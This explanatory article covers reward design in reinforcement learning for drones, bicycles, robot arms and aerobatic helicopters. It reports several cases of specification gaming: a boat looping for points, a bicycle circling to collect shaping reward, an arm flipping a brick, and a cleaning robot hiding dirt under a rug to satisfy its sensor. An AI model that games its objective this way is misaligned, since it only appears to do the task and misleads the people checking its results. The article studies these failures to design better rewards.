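# Reward design and specification gaming in reinforcement learning for physical control

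## How a machine is trained to move by reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that grades the result, and adjusts itself to get higher numbers, without being shown the right decision. Many people know the method from AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Engineers also use it to train controllers, the software that turns the sensor readings of an aircraft, a drone or a walking robot into commands for its motors.

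Engineers traditionally design a controller by modeling the machine's physics in equations, simplifying them and deriving a control law. This works well near the conditions the engineer had in mind and worse as the machine departs from them, for instance when a drone picks up a heavy load. In reinforcement learning, the machine learns by practice instead, and the engineer writes a formula, called the reward, to score its attempts. The reward is a computable proxy for what the engineer wants, and the machine can score well on it without doing the intended task. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking.

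### The loop and the return

Training repeats a cycle. The learner receives an observation of the machine's situation, and its policy, the function that maps observations to commands, produces an action. The machine and its surroundings then move to a new state, and the learner receives a reward, a single number for that time step. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026) ran this cycle 50 times a second for a palm-sized drone with four rotors. The observation held the drone's distance from its target, orientation, speed, rotation and previous command. The action set a total thrust and three desired rates of rotation, which a conventional controller on board converted into motor speeds. Each episode, or practice flight, lasted at most 5 seconds, or 250 steps. A termination condition ended the episode early if the drone strayed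 more than 0.6 metres.

The learner does not chase the next reward. It maximises the return, the sum of all the rewards in an episode with later ones counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Saj and colleagues set it at 0.99, so a reward one second ahead counts for about 60 percent of an immediate one, and a reward at the end of a 5-second flight for about 8 percent. Summing rewards over time lets a policy give up some reward now to earn more later. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a drone that relays wireless signals and must leave a dense crowd of users to recharge. Each step of the trip earns less than staying would, but a drone that stays runs out of battery and earns nothing after that.

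The policy is usually a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over possible commands, so it issues slightly different commands on different flights. A policy-gradient method collects a batch of flights, estimates which commands led to higher returns than expected, and adjusts the network's parameters to make those commands more probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a version called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits each update by giving no further gain once a command's probability has changed by more than a set fraction (Saj and colleagues used 20 percent). Nothing in this procedure is specific to flying, so the policy improves at whatever the reward function computes.

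### A hovering quadrotor

Saj and colleagues published the weights of their reward for hovering, and a cut-down version makes a convenient running example. It keeps four of the eight terms:

reward = 4 − 30d² − wc² − 100 (the last term only on a crash)

Here d is the distance from the target in metres, and c is the change in commanded rotation rate since the previous step, in radians per second. The 4 is a bonus for still being in the air. The other three terms penalise position error, abrupt commands and crashing. The weight w scales the penalty for abrupt commands, and Saj and colleagues set it to 0.5.

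Two hypothetical flights each last the full 250 steps. Flight A stays within 5 centimetres of the target but jerks at every step. Flight B stays 20 centimetres away and hardly changes its commands.

| | Flight A (close, jerky) | Flight B (off target, smooth) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d | 0.05 m | 0.20 m |
| Command change c | 1.0 rad/s | 0.1 rad/s |
| Reward per step, w = 0.5 | 4 − 0.075 − 0.5 = 3.425 | 4 − 1.2 − 0.005 = 2.795 |
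| Return, w = 0.5 | 315 | 257 |
| Reward per step, w = 2 | 4 − 0.075 − 2 = 1.925 | 4 − 1.2 − 0.02 = 2.78 |
| Return, w = 2 | 177 | 255 |

With w at 0.5, the jerky flight scores comfortably higher than the other. With w at 2, it scores lower by an even wider margin. The order flips at a weight of about 1.14, although the flights themselves are the same. A learner trained under one weight will move towards flight A, and under the other towards flight B. The designer has to decide which is the better hover, since physics does not settle it, and usually does so by picking a weight, training, watching the result and picking again.

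The effect of a crash penalty depends on how it compares with what the machine would gain or lose by continuing to fly. Suppose that early in training a policy can at best stay half a metre from the target. The position penalty is then 7.5 a step against a bonus of 4, so each step loses 3.5 and a full flight loses about 320. Crashing immediately by leaving the 0.6-metre box loses little more than 100. Crashing therefore scores better for that policy, and a learner may practise it before finding out how to hover. A crash penalty of 500 would make staying in the box the better option.

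Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, used this dependence to train the same model of drone to fly in three ways. They kept the learning algorithm the same and changed only the reward weights and the termination conditions, producing a baseline flyer, a faster "acrobatic" one and a slow, gentle one for inspection work. For the gentle one, they cut the speed at which an episode ends to a quarter of the baseline's value. They also lowered the penalty on abrupt commands from 0.1 to 0.02, because a heavy penalty combined with strict limits on rotation left the drone with a large steady error. Presumably, correcting the error then incurred a larger penalty than the error itself. In 100 simulated test flights per policy, the steady errors stayed within 2 percent of the target. They have not yet flown any of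 the three on hardware.

The crash term is a sparse reward, given only when a rare event occurs. The other terms are dense, meaning they have a value at every step. *E2E-Fly* (2026), which describes a system for training and deploying quadrotor policies, combines the two in its hovering reward, with sparse terms for reaching the goal and for colliding, and dense terms for progress, speed and commands. An untrained policy almost never succeeds by accident, so a reward for success alone gives it almost nothing to learn from. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising learners, describe this problem in NetHack, a dungeon game whose final goal is easy to detect but reached so rarely that rewarding it alone gives the learner no usable signal. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping. Shaping can change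 which policy is best unless it has a special form, called potential-based. In NetHack, the usual substitute was the game's score, and at a competition in 2021 many high-scoring programs stayed in the early levels killing monsters and made no progress towards the goal.

### Why the practice happens in a simulator

An untrained policy crashes often. Lagos Suarez and colleagues needed 6 million steps at 100 steps a second for each policy, or nearly 17 hours of continuous flight, and the inspection policy spent roughly its first 700,000 steps learning to stay within its limits. As Bista remarks, a drone cannot freely crash thousands of times in the real world, but it can in simulation. Many simulated drones can also train at once. Saj and colleagues ran 8,192 copies in parallel, so every simulated second produced more than two hours of flight experience. A simulator also provides the drone's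 exact position and velocity, which makes the reward easy to compute.

However, the simulator is wrong in places. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, attributes this to the abstractions and approximations that every simulation relies on. The resulting difference between simulator and hardware, called the sim-to-real gap, makes the same policy behave differently on the real machine. Saj and colleagues attributed the gap on their drone to small asymmetries in mass, worn motors, sagging battery voltage and disturbed air near the ground. When a policy trained in simulation works on the real machine without further training, this is called zero-shot transfer.

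Domain randomisation is the most common defence. The designer varies the simulator's physical parameters during training, such as mass, friction or the delay between command and response, so that the policy learns to cope with a range of machines that should include the real one. Too much variation can make the policy perform worse. Saj and colleagues trained one drone controller in an undisturbed simulator and another under random pushes of up to 0.1 newtons, about a third of the drone's weight. On the real drone, in calm conditions and with no added load, the undisturbed controller had an average position error (root mean square) of 0.074 metres. The randomised controller's error was 0.111 metres, and it shook visibly, apparently because it treated ordinary sensor noise as the start of another push. The team judged it unsafe to fly with added weight. The undisturbed controller did fly with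 25 percent extra mass, but its error rose to 0.160 metres. The study tested only one drone and one rather blunt form of randomisation, using random forces and torques, so it is stronger evidence against careless ranges than against the technique itself.

*Physical AI* (2026), another survey, describes an automatic variant that starts from measured real-world values and widens or narrows each parameter's range according to how well the policy performs at the edges of that range. This variant can only help with parameters that somebody thought to randomise.

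Widening the ranges as the policy improves is close to a curriculum, a schedule that starts with easy versions of a task and makes them harder. For the hovering drone, a curriculum might at first start each flight level and 10 centimetres from the target, then a metre away, then tilted, then tumbling. To move to the next level, the policy must pass a test called a curriculum gate, such as settling near the target in nine flights out of ten. The gate is another formula that someone has to write, and a policy can pass it for the wrong reasons, just as it can with reward.

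### Gaming, bad learning and failure on hardware

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and most later work follows this definition. They take the specification to include the reward, the training environment and every assumption about that environment that never occurred to the designer. Dharna and colleagues therefore divide the cases into two groups.

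In some cases, the reward itself is flawed. The standard example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which a learner received the game's score as its reward, and the score came from hitting targets along the course. The learner found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, repeatedly catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. Fixing a flawed reward requires changing what the learner is rewarded for.

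In the other cases, the reward is reasonable but the environment allows something the designer assumed was impossible. For example, the hovering drone's target might lie just above the simulated floor, and a programming error might make the floor push upwards on anything within a few centimetres. A policy could then switch off the motors, let this force hold the drone up, and collect almost the full 4 points a step, with no position error and perfectly smooth commands. The designer should fix the floor rather than the reward formula, which already describes a good hover correctly.

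Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between these cases fuzzy. It is fuzzy because one can judge a reward only together with the environment in which the learner collects it. In CoastRunners, the same reward might have produced a boat that raced if the designers had left the lagoon out of the course.

A policy that performs badly may have failed to learn rather than gamed its reward. Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, so the two problems need different remedies. A better algorithm can even make gaming worse by finding an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. A useful check is to score the intended behaviour under the same reward, using a hand-written controller or a human operator, and compare that with the policy's score. The CoastRunners boat outscored people who played the game properly, so its learning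 worked and its reward was misspecified. The drone that crashes to escape the position penalty scores below −100, whereas flight A scored 315, so the drone has learned badly, although the reward weights partly encouraged the crash. The check settles only the clear cases, because a learner can also get stuck in a loophole that earns less reward than the real task but is easier to find.

Training records also help diagnose problems. According to Bista, reward hacking typically shows up as a rising reward while a real measure of the task worsens, and a simulator bug shows up as impossible behaviour. Success from only one random starting point suggests that the training is fragile. When a learner makes no progress, he suggests checking whether a random policy ever receives a positive reward and whether a scripted expert can solve the task.

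Failure on hardware differs from the earlier cases because the policy earns its reward and does the task in the simulator, but fails on real motors. The shaking controller of Saj and colleagues is an example. In principle the remedy is to change the simulator or the randomisation, but engineers often change the reward as well. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) describes one reward for simulation results and a second for policies that will fly a real aircraft. The second has looser terms for position and speed and a larger penalty on the difference between successive commands. In the running example, the larger penalty amounts to raising w. Perfect simulated motors can follow flight A's commands with no ill effect, so a designer who looks only at the simulated position error has little reason to prefer flight B.

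## Shaping rewards that changed the task: a bicycle and a toy brick

Shaping gives a learner extra reward for progress, and that reward becomes part of what the learner maximises. In 1998, a learner controlling a simulated bicycle learned to collect such rewards indefinitely without reaching its goal. In 2017, a simulated robot arm meant to stack one toy brick on another turned the brick upside down instead. A theorem from 1999 gives a form of shaping that would have removed the incentive for the bicycle's behaviour but would have done little to correct the arm's.

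### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) first trained learners only to balance a bicycle. Randløv (1998) describes the set-up in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, an article for a Danish physics magazine. The learner observed how far the bicycle leaned, the speed and acceleration of the lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. At every step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight sideways. The only reward was a penalty for falling over. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride covered 7 metres. The 40 learners fell about 500 times on average before they could keep the bicycle up for 1,000 seconds, at which point Randløv stopped the training.

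A beginner falls constantly, so it can learn a lot from a penalty for falling, but a rider who falls within 7 metres never receives a reward for reaching a distant goal. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore used shaping, an idea reinforcement learning took from behavioural psychology. In their first experiments, they rewarded the learner for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on a later paper of the same title, quotes their explanation: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function."

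Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the goal is 130 metres from the starting point and the bicycle circles the start at a radius of 30 metres. It earns 1 point for every metre it moves closer to the goal and 100 points for arriving, and it loses nothing for moving away. The table follows one lap, starting from the point on the circle farthest from the goal. The last column shows what the bicycle would earn if it also lost 1 point for every metre it moved away.

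| Quarter of the lap | Distance to goal | Reward, approach only | Reward, retreat penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far point to one side | 160 m to 133.4 m | +26.6 | +26.6 |
| Side to near point | 133.4 m to 100 m | +33.4 | +33.4 |
| Near point to other side | 100 m to 133.4 m | 0 | −33.4 |
| Other side to far point | 133.4 m to 160 m | 0 | −26.6 |
| Whole lap | | +60 | 0 |

Riding straight to the goal earns 230 points, 130 for the approach and 100 for arriving, and ends the episode. Four laps earn 240, and the bicycle can then start a fifth. A steep discount would reduce the value of later laps enough to make the direct ride worth more again, but it would also reduce the value of reaching anything far away.

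A small time penalty does not necessarily help either. In Klassen's version of the problem, every step has a penalty of 1 point, and every step in the right direction also has a reward of 3. One step forward and one step back then give a net gain of 1 point, so the bicycle can keep collecting reward by going back and forth. A larger penalty would stop this, but it can also encourage the agent to end the episode early, as happened in the jet experiments described later.

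The bicycle's policy counts as specification gaming under the previous section's test, which compares the policy's score with that of the intended behaviour. Its learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ), had worked. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the CoastRunners boat's behaviour to the same kind of mistake, a shaping reward for hitting targets that made going in circles the best policy.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

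The last column of the table suggests the repair, which is to take back on the way out whatever the bicycle earned on the way in. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. When the machine moves from state s to state s′, the learner receives, on top of the ordinary reward, the amount

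F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem holds that, for any choice of Φ, a policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round.

The proof only requires adding up the extra rewards. Let a ride pass through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. With each reward discounted in the usual way, the shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

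The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) between the second bracket and the third, and so on down the line, like the sections of a telescope sliding into one another. Only the two ends survive:

total shaping = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the ride goes on indefinitely, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the ride began. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Klassen proves the result differently, by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines the best achievable return, and points out that the shift is the same for every policy, including suboptimal ones. A policy 5 points short of the best one is still 5 points short after shaping, so nearly optimal policies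 stay nearly optimal.

For the bicycle, let the potential Φ be 130 minus the distance to the goal in metres. Φ is then 0 at the start, 30 at the nearest point of the circle, −30 at the farthest and 130 at the goal. A lap, like any closed path, begins and ends at the same potential, so without discounting it earns zero, as in the last column of the table.

With discounting, the shaping rewards from a single lap may add up to slightly more or less than zero, but over an endless ride from the start they total −Φ(s₀) = 0, whether the bicycle circles or stays put. This guarantee depends on the factor γ in the formula. Suppose a designer leaves it out and uses the difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and rewards lose 10 percent of their value over half a lap. The bicycle gains 60 points on the approach, and the 60 it later loses count for only 54. Each lap then earns about 6 points, while standing still earns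 nothing. Progress rewards in drone racing, discussed later, are closely related to this distance-based potential.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any added reward of another form can make the learner prefer an inferior policy. The proof shows that this happens in some possible task, so a different form may well be harmless in a particular one. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later described the full set of changes to a reward that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

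### The gap between the best policy and the learned one

The theorem concerns the best policy, which a learner may never find. A potential of zero everywhere satisfies the theorem but gives the learner no help, and a badly chosen potential can make learning harder. Suppose a river separates the bicycle from its goal and the only bridge is behind the start. A potential based on distance to the goal then takes away a point for every metre the bicycle rides towards the bridge. Crossing the bridge is still the best policy, but a learner may take a very long time to discover it. More generally, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that even a reward whose optimum is exactly the controller the engineer wants often results in slow convergence and local minima.

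Many learning algorithms, including the one used for the bicycle, keep a table or network of Q-values, which estimate the return that will follow from each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose Q-values are initialized according to the potential. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess about which states are promising. Shaping preserves the optimum because enough experience will correct a bad guess, but the theorem does not limit how much experience that takes.

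The best guess would be the true value of each state, the highest return obtainable from it. Klassen notes that this choice would make learning easy. Anyone who knew those values would already have solved the task, so designers approximate them. Ng and colleagues used an approximation in a grid world where each step subtracts 1 point and a move goes in the intended direction 80 percent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They reasoned that a step towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress, so they set the potential to minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8. For a harder version, in which the learner had to collect four flags in order, they based the potential on how many flags it had already collected.

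The end of an episode also matters, because the telescoped sum leaves a term γⁿΦ(sₙ) that vanishes over an endless ride but not over a short one. Suppose that a fall earns a reward of −100 and ends the episode, and that there is no discounting. One rider dashes for the goal and falls 10 metres short, having collected 120 points of shaping, for a total of 20. Another keeps its balance at the start until time runs out and scores 0. Under the original reward they would score −100 and 0, so shaping has reversed their order even though every step followed the formula.

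The remedy is to set the potential to zero at every ending. The fall then lowers the potential from 120 to 0, which removes all 120 shaping points and restores the −100. Arriving at the goal also removes the shaping points and leaves the 100 points for the arrival. Klassen states this condition for tasks without discounting, but short episodes need it with discounting too. At the end of a 5-second hovering flight, for instance, leftover potential would still count for about 8 percent of its value.

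### The brick that ended upside down

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated robot arm whose task was to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and a three-fingered gripper, and the team modelled it on a real arm in their laboratory at DeepMind. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds.

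Their published reward has these parts:

| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1.00 |
| Distance from the fingers to the first brick | rises smoothly from 0 to 0.125 |
| While grasped, distance from the first brick to the stacking position | rises smoothly from 0.25 to 0.5 |

The arm evidently earned these values at every step when the condition held, since Popov and colleagues treat an average return above 100 as a sign of robust stacking. They compared four combinations of rewards. With only the stacking reward, which describes the task correctly, the arm made no progress. Adding the reward for lifting the brick taught it to grasp, but very slowly. A further reward for getting close to the brick helped it learn to grasp faster, but it still did not learn to stack. Only the full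 set, including the smooth distance terms, produced an arm that stacked. The full set is not potential-based, because it keeps rewarding the arm for staying in a good state, so shaping rewards can work without that form.

Popov and colleagues list three failures from earlier versions of the reward. In one, the arm learned to grip the brick in a way that was useless for stacking. In another, it kept holding the brick because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. In the third, it flipped the brick over because the grasping reward was "calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick".

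The arm's failure to let go of the brick looks like bad learning rather than gaming, because letting go would have led to a higher score that the arm had not found. With the published reward values, an arm holding the brick near the stacking position earns at most 0.5 a step. If it earned nothing for ten steps after letting go, it would lose at most 5 points, and stacking would make up for that within another ten steps.

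The flip became the famous case mostly through Krakovna and colleagues, who tell it somewhat differently. In their account, the arm's reward was the height of the brick's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the brick. This is a reasonable way to detect stacking, since the bottom of a stacked brick sits one brick's height above the table, but the bottom face of an upside-down brick is at about the same height. Flipping the brick therefore gets about the same reward as stacking it, and is much easier.

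The two accounts agree on the behaviour and on the mistake, which was measuring height from the wrong part of the brick. They differ on the purpose of the faulty term. Popov and colleagues describe it as a reward for grasping, an intermediate step, whereas Krakovna and colleagues describe it as the objective itself. The original account is more likely to be right about the experiment, but is very brief and does not give the faulty formula.

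If the height was the objective, potential-based shaping would not have helped, because it preserves the optimum of whatever reward it is added to, and under this reward flipping was about as good as stacking. If the height was a grasping reward added to a correct reward for stacking, the theorem would have guaranteed that stacking remained the best policy, but it probably was already. On the published values, a flipped brick that counted as grasped would earn at most 0.5 a step, or 75 over an episode, well below the 100 or more for reliable stacking. The arm had learned a loophole that earned less than stacking but was easier to find. Rewritten as a potential, the same faulty height would have rewarded the flip only once instead of at every step, but it would still have steered the arm towards flipping, so in either case someone had to correct the reference point.

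Following the theorem would have prevented the bicycle failure. The reward for reaching the goal was sound, but the added reward made circling better than arriving. If the added reward had been based on a potential, circling would have earned nothing extra, though the agent would still have had to learn how to reach the goal.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, added correct shaping to a wrong reward for a simulated cleaning robot on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and its reward came from a sensor that counted squares not visibly dirty. The potential-based shaping drew the robot towards the nearest dirt, or towards the bin when it was carrying dirt. After 500 practice episodes, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor, but it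 had covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin. The shaping helped the robot find dirt, but the reward did not distinguish between removing it and hiding it.

Osei then penalised covering dirt and holding on to it until the end of the episode. The robot stopped using the rug and delivered two of the four patches, with the same sensor score of 23. The penalty does not account for all of the improvement, since this robot also trained for 300 more episodes and learned partly from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, where new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, the robot's real performance fell back towards that of the original. Osei trained and tested both robots on a single floor plan. The experiment still illustrates the limit of shaping, because the fix had to come from outside it.

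For the brick, Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller description of success, in which the top face must be above the bottom face and the bottom face must line up with the top of the other brick. They warn that it is easy to leave out one such condition.

Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without the intermediate rewards. They started each episode at a random point along a successful attempt by a previously trained controller, so the arm sometimes began with the brick already in its grip or nearly in place. Close to the end of the task, even an untrained arm sometimes succeeds by accident, so it can learn from a reward for stacking and nothing else. Every arm trained this way learned to stack within 1 million steps, less than an hour of practice on 16 simulated robots. The method needs a person or a controller that can already do at least part of the task, but it doesn't reward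 the arm for turning the brick over.

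## Helicopter aerobatics with objectives taken from expert pilots

Popov and colleagues took their successful attempts from an existing controller, but in model-helicopter aerobatics, expert human pilots could fly manoeuvres that no computer had managed. From about 2004 to 2010, a Stanford group led by Andrew Ng, who had also worked on the shaping theorem, used recordings of such pilots to build both a simulator and a reward. The reward measured how closely the helicopter followed a planned flight, so the group did not have to write a formula for a good loop.

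The method builds on earlier work on gentler flying. In *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Kim and colleagues fitted a model of a helicopter's physics to flight data and used it to learn hovering and several competition manoeuvres. *Inverted Autonomous Helicopter Flight Via Reinforcement Learning* (2004) used the same approach for sustained upside-down flight. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) added repeated flips and rolls, and a manoeuvre called a funnel, in which the helicopter flies sideways in a circle with its nose or tail towards the centre.

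### A physics model fitted to recorded flights

Algorithms that collect their own training data usually try unfamiliar commands. Doing this on a 6-kilogram helicopter would have caused crashes, so Abbeel and colleagues had a pilot collect the data. For the flips and rolls, he flew for 5 minutes, moving each of the four controls back and forth at varying frequencies. Two controls tilt the helicopter forwards, backwards or sideways, and another turns its tail. The fourth, called the collective, sets the thrust by changing the angle of all the main rotor's blades together. Negative collective reverses the thrust, which allows a helicopter to fly upside down.

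The recordings gave the helicopter's state, the pilot's commands and the resulting accelerations. The team then fitted six formulas, one for each direction of movement and rotation. The formula for acceleration along the rotor's axis was

acceleration = A × (speed along the axis) + (gravity along the axis) + C × collective + E × (total speed) + D

plus random noise. A describes drag, C the effect of the collective, and D a constant offset. E describes the extra lift a rotor gains when it moves forward into air it has not already pushed downwards. Linear regression finds the values that best match the recorded accelerations. To simulate a flight, the computer predicts the accelerations, adds them up over a short interval to get new speeds and positions, and repeats.

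The formulas express everything relative to the helicopter's body. Apart from gravity, the forces on a helicopter do not depend on which way up it is, so the team could model upside-down flight using data from upright flight. This was useful because their sensors were much less accurate when the helicopter was upside down.

They computed a controller in this simulator and tried it on the helicopter. If it flew badly, they added the new flight data to the recordings, refitted the model and computed another controller. The first model was good enough for flips and rolls, but the funnels took two more rounds.

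### From a quadratic cost to a controller

The group wrote the reward as a cost to minimise, which is the same thing with the sign reversed. In simplified form:

cost per step = q × (tracking error)² + r × (command)² + w × (change in command)²

The tracking error is the difference between the helicopter's actual state and its target state at that moment. Position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate each have their own weights, and the full cost function has 24 squared terms. Squaring makes a 2-metre error count four times as much as a 1-metre error. The last term discourages abrupt commands, like the penalty in the hovering reward.

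When the cost is quadratic and the dynamics are linear, a computer can calculate the best controller without trial and error. The linear quadratic regulator does this by working backwards from the end of the flight. Suppose the helicopter is e metres from its target with one step left, a command u moves it to e + u, and the cost is (e + u)² + u². The best command is u = −e/2, which leaves a cost of e²/2. This is again a constant times e², so the same calculation works for the step before, where the best command is −0.6e. Repeating the calculation back to the start gives a rule for how strongly to correct each error at every moment of the flight.

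A helicopter's dynamics are nonlinear, so the team used differential dynamic programming. The algorithm simulates a flight, approximates the physics around that flight with linear equations, calculates the best controller for those equations, and repeats with the new controller. For flips and rolls, it initially failed to converge because the target was too far from anything the helicopter could fly. The team first altered the simulated physics to move the helicopter 99.9 percent of the way to its target at each step, then gradually reduced this fraction to zero. This resembles a curriculum in which the physics gets harder instead of the task.

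The first cost function had no penalty for changing commands. On the real helicopter, its controllers switched rapidly between high and low commands and flew poorly. Adding the penalty worked well for the funnels, but flips and rolls need some abrupt commands. For these, the team first calculated the best sequence of commands for a flight without disturbances. They then designed a second controller, penalising changes in the deviation from that sequence instead of changes in the commands themselves. This allowed the sharp inputs that a flip requires without penalty, while still penalising jerky corrections.

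Wind and modelling errors also left the helicopter persistently off its target orientation. The team added a running total of past orientation errors to the cost, so that a small error adds up to a large penalty if it lasts. Without this term for heading, the funnel controllers were off by 20 to 40 degrees, which made the linear approximations so inaccurate that the controllers often failed entirely. A similar term for position did not help, and a large weight on it often made the helicopter unstable.

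### Choosing weights by watching the pilot

Picking weights for 24 reward terms by trial and error is slow, and a bad choice can destroy the helicopter. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. The designer lists the features that might matter, such as squared position error and squared change in command. The algorithm compares the expert's totals for these features with those of its current policy and chooses weights under which the expert scores better. It then computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats the process until the policy behaves similarly to the expert. A later approach infers rewards from people's choices between pairs of attempts.

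Abbeel and colleagues found that the algorithm's intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly. They instead applied its principle by hand, looking for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot and raising or lowering the weights on those features. For the flip, they spent about an hour finding weights that let the helicopter flip indefinitely in the simulator. The real helicopter oscillated with those weights, whereas the pilot's flips did not, so they increased the penalty on changing commands. They could use the recording of the pilot to judge the result and identify which weight to change, but they still had to choose the features and the size of each adjustment themselves.

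The helicopter flew the resulting tail-in funnel at 5.3 metres per second with a radius of 5 metres, which requires a tilt of about 30 degrees. Over 12 circuits, its root-mean-square position error was 1.5 metres and its heading error 15 degrees. The team says expert pilots can maintain this accuracy for one or two circuits at most, but it published no comparable measurements of pilots.

### Why a target path is hard to write

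The cost function needs a target for every moment of the flight. Abbeel (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning for Autonomous Flight and Surgical Robotics*, notes that the target must include both position and orientation over time and obey the helicopter's dynamics. The obvious target for a flip, one full turn on the spot, violates those dynamics because the thrust points sideways when the helicopter is on its side, so nothing holds it up. The helicopter falls, then regains height by reversing its thrust once it is upside down.

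No controller can reach zero error on such a target. As with the two hovering flights, the weights determine which errors the controller makes, such as losing height or falling behind in the rotation, and with either error the helicopter does not fly the target flip.

A target that the helicopter can fly largely removes this problem. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, penalised departures from the target path, the target commands and the target changes in command. If the target is flyable and the model is correct, following it exactly incurs no penalty, whatever the weights. The weights then affect only how the helicopter recovers from disturbances. This probably explains why the group later found that a fairly wide range of rewards worked well with demonstrated targets, but often not with hand-written ones. Reference motions that the machine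 cannot execute also cause problems in the later case of a simulated humanoid.

### Inferring the flight the pilot intended

A recorded flight is flyable by definition, but it contains the pilot's mistakes. Even an expert drifts out of position during repeated flips, and a controller that tracks a single recording will copy the drift. Averaging several recordings doesn't work either, because the pilot flies at a slightly different pace each time. Two seconds in, the helicopter may be upside down in one recording and nearly upright again in another, and the average of the two positions may not fit the helicopter's dynamics.

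Coates and colleagues instead treated the intended flight as a hidden path and each demonstration as a distorted copy of it. The copies differ from the path through random errors, slow drift in position and changes of pace. Their algorithm estimates the path as follows:

1. It starts by lining up the demonstrations with the hidden path at evenly spaced times.
2. It calculates the most likely path given the aligned demonstrations and the physics model, and updates its estimates of how noisy each of these is.
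3. It realigns every demonstration with the new path, stretching or compressing time where necessary.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the answer settles.

The algorithm also corrects the physics model wherever its predictions consistently differ from the demonstrations. The team could add the kind of advice a novice pilot receives, such as keeping a flip in one place or a loop in a vertical plane. They allowed a margin of error in this advice because a helicopter cannot flip perfectly in place. The loops on the inferred path were rounder and more consistent than the pilot's, although the team had not specified that loops should be round.

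Aligning the demonstrations also made a better physics model possible. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, report that the original model's predictions of vertical acceleration were wrong by up to 3g, or three times the acceleration of gravity, in some aggressive manoeuvres. They attribute this mainly to what the model leaves out, such as the air stirred up by the rotor. This air is hard to measure, but its effect tends to be similar at the same point in each repetition of a manoeuvre. They therefore fitted a separate model for each moment t of the flight, and gave data from another moment t′ the weight

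W = exp(−(t − t′)² / σ²)

with σ usually between 1 and 2 seconds. With σ at 1 second, data from one second away count for 37 percent as much as data from the moment itself, and data from two seconds away for about 2 percent. These models are accurate only near the planned flight, which is where the controller is trying to stay.

### Airshows, engine failure and chaos

By 2010 the group needed 20 minutes of general flight data, which it could reuse for every manoeuvre, and about ten demonstrations of each new manoeuvre or airshow. It usually kept the best five. Teaching the helicopter a new manoeuvre took less than an hour.

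In the tic-toc manoeuvre, the helicopter hangs with its tail down and pitches about 30 degrees back and forth. The group had repeatedly failed to fly it with hand-written targets, but the helicopter flew it on the first attempt with a target inferred from demonstrations. For rolls in place, the standard deviation in position fell from about 4.6 metres to 2.3. The new method also used less thrust, but the group had changed the target and the physics model together, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

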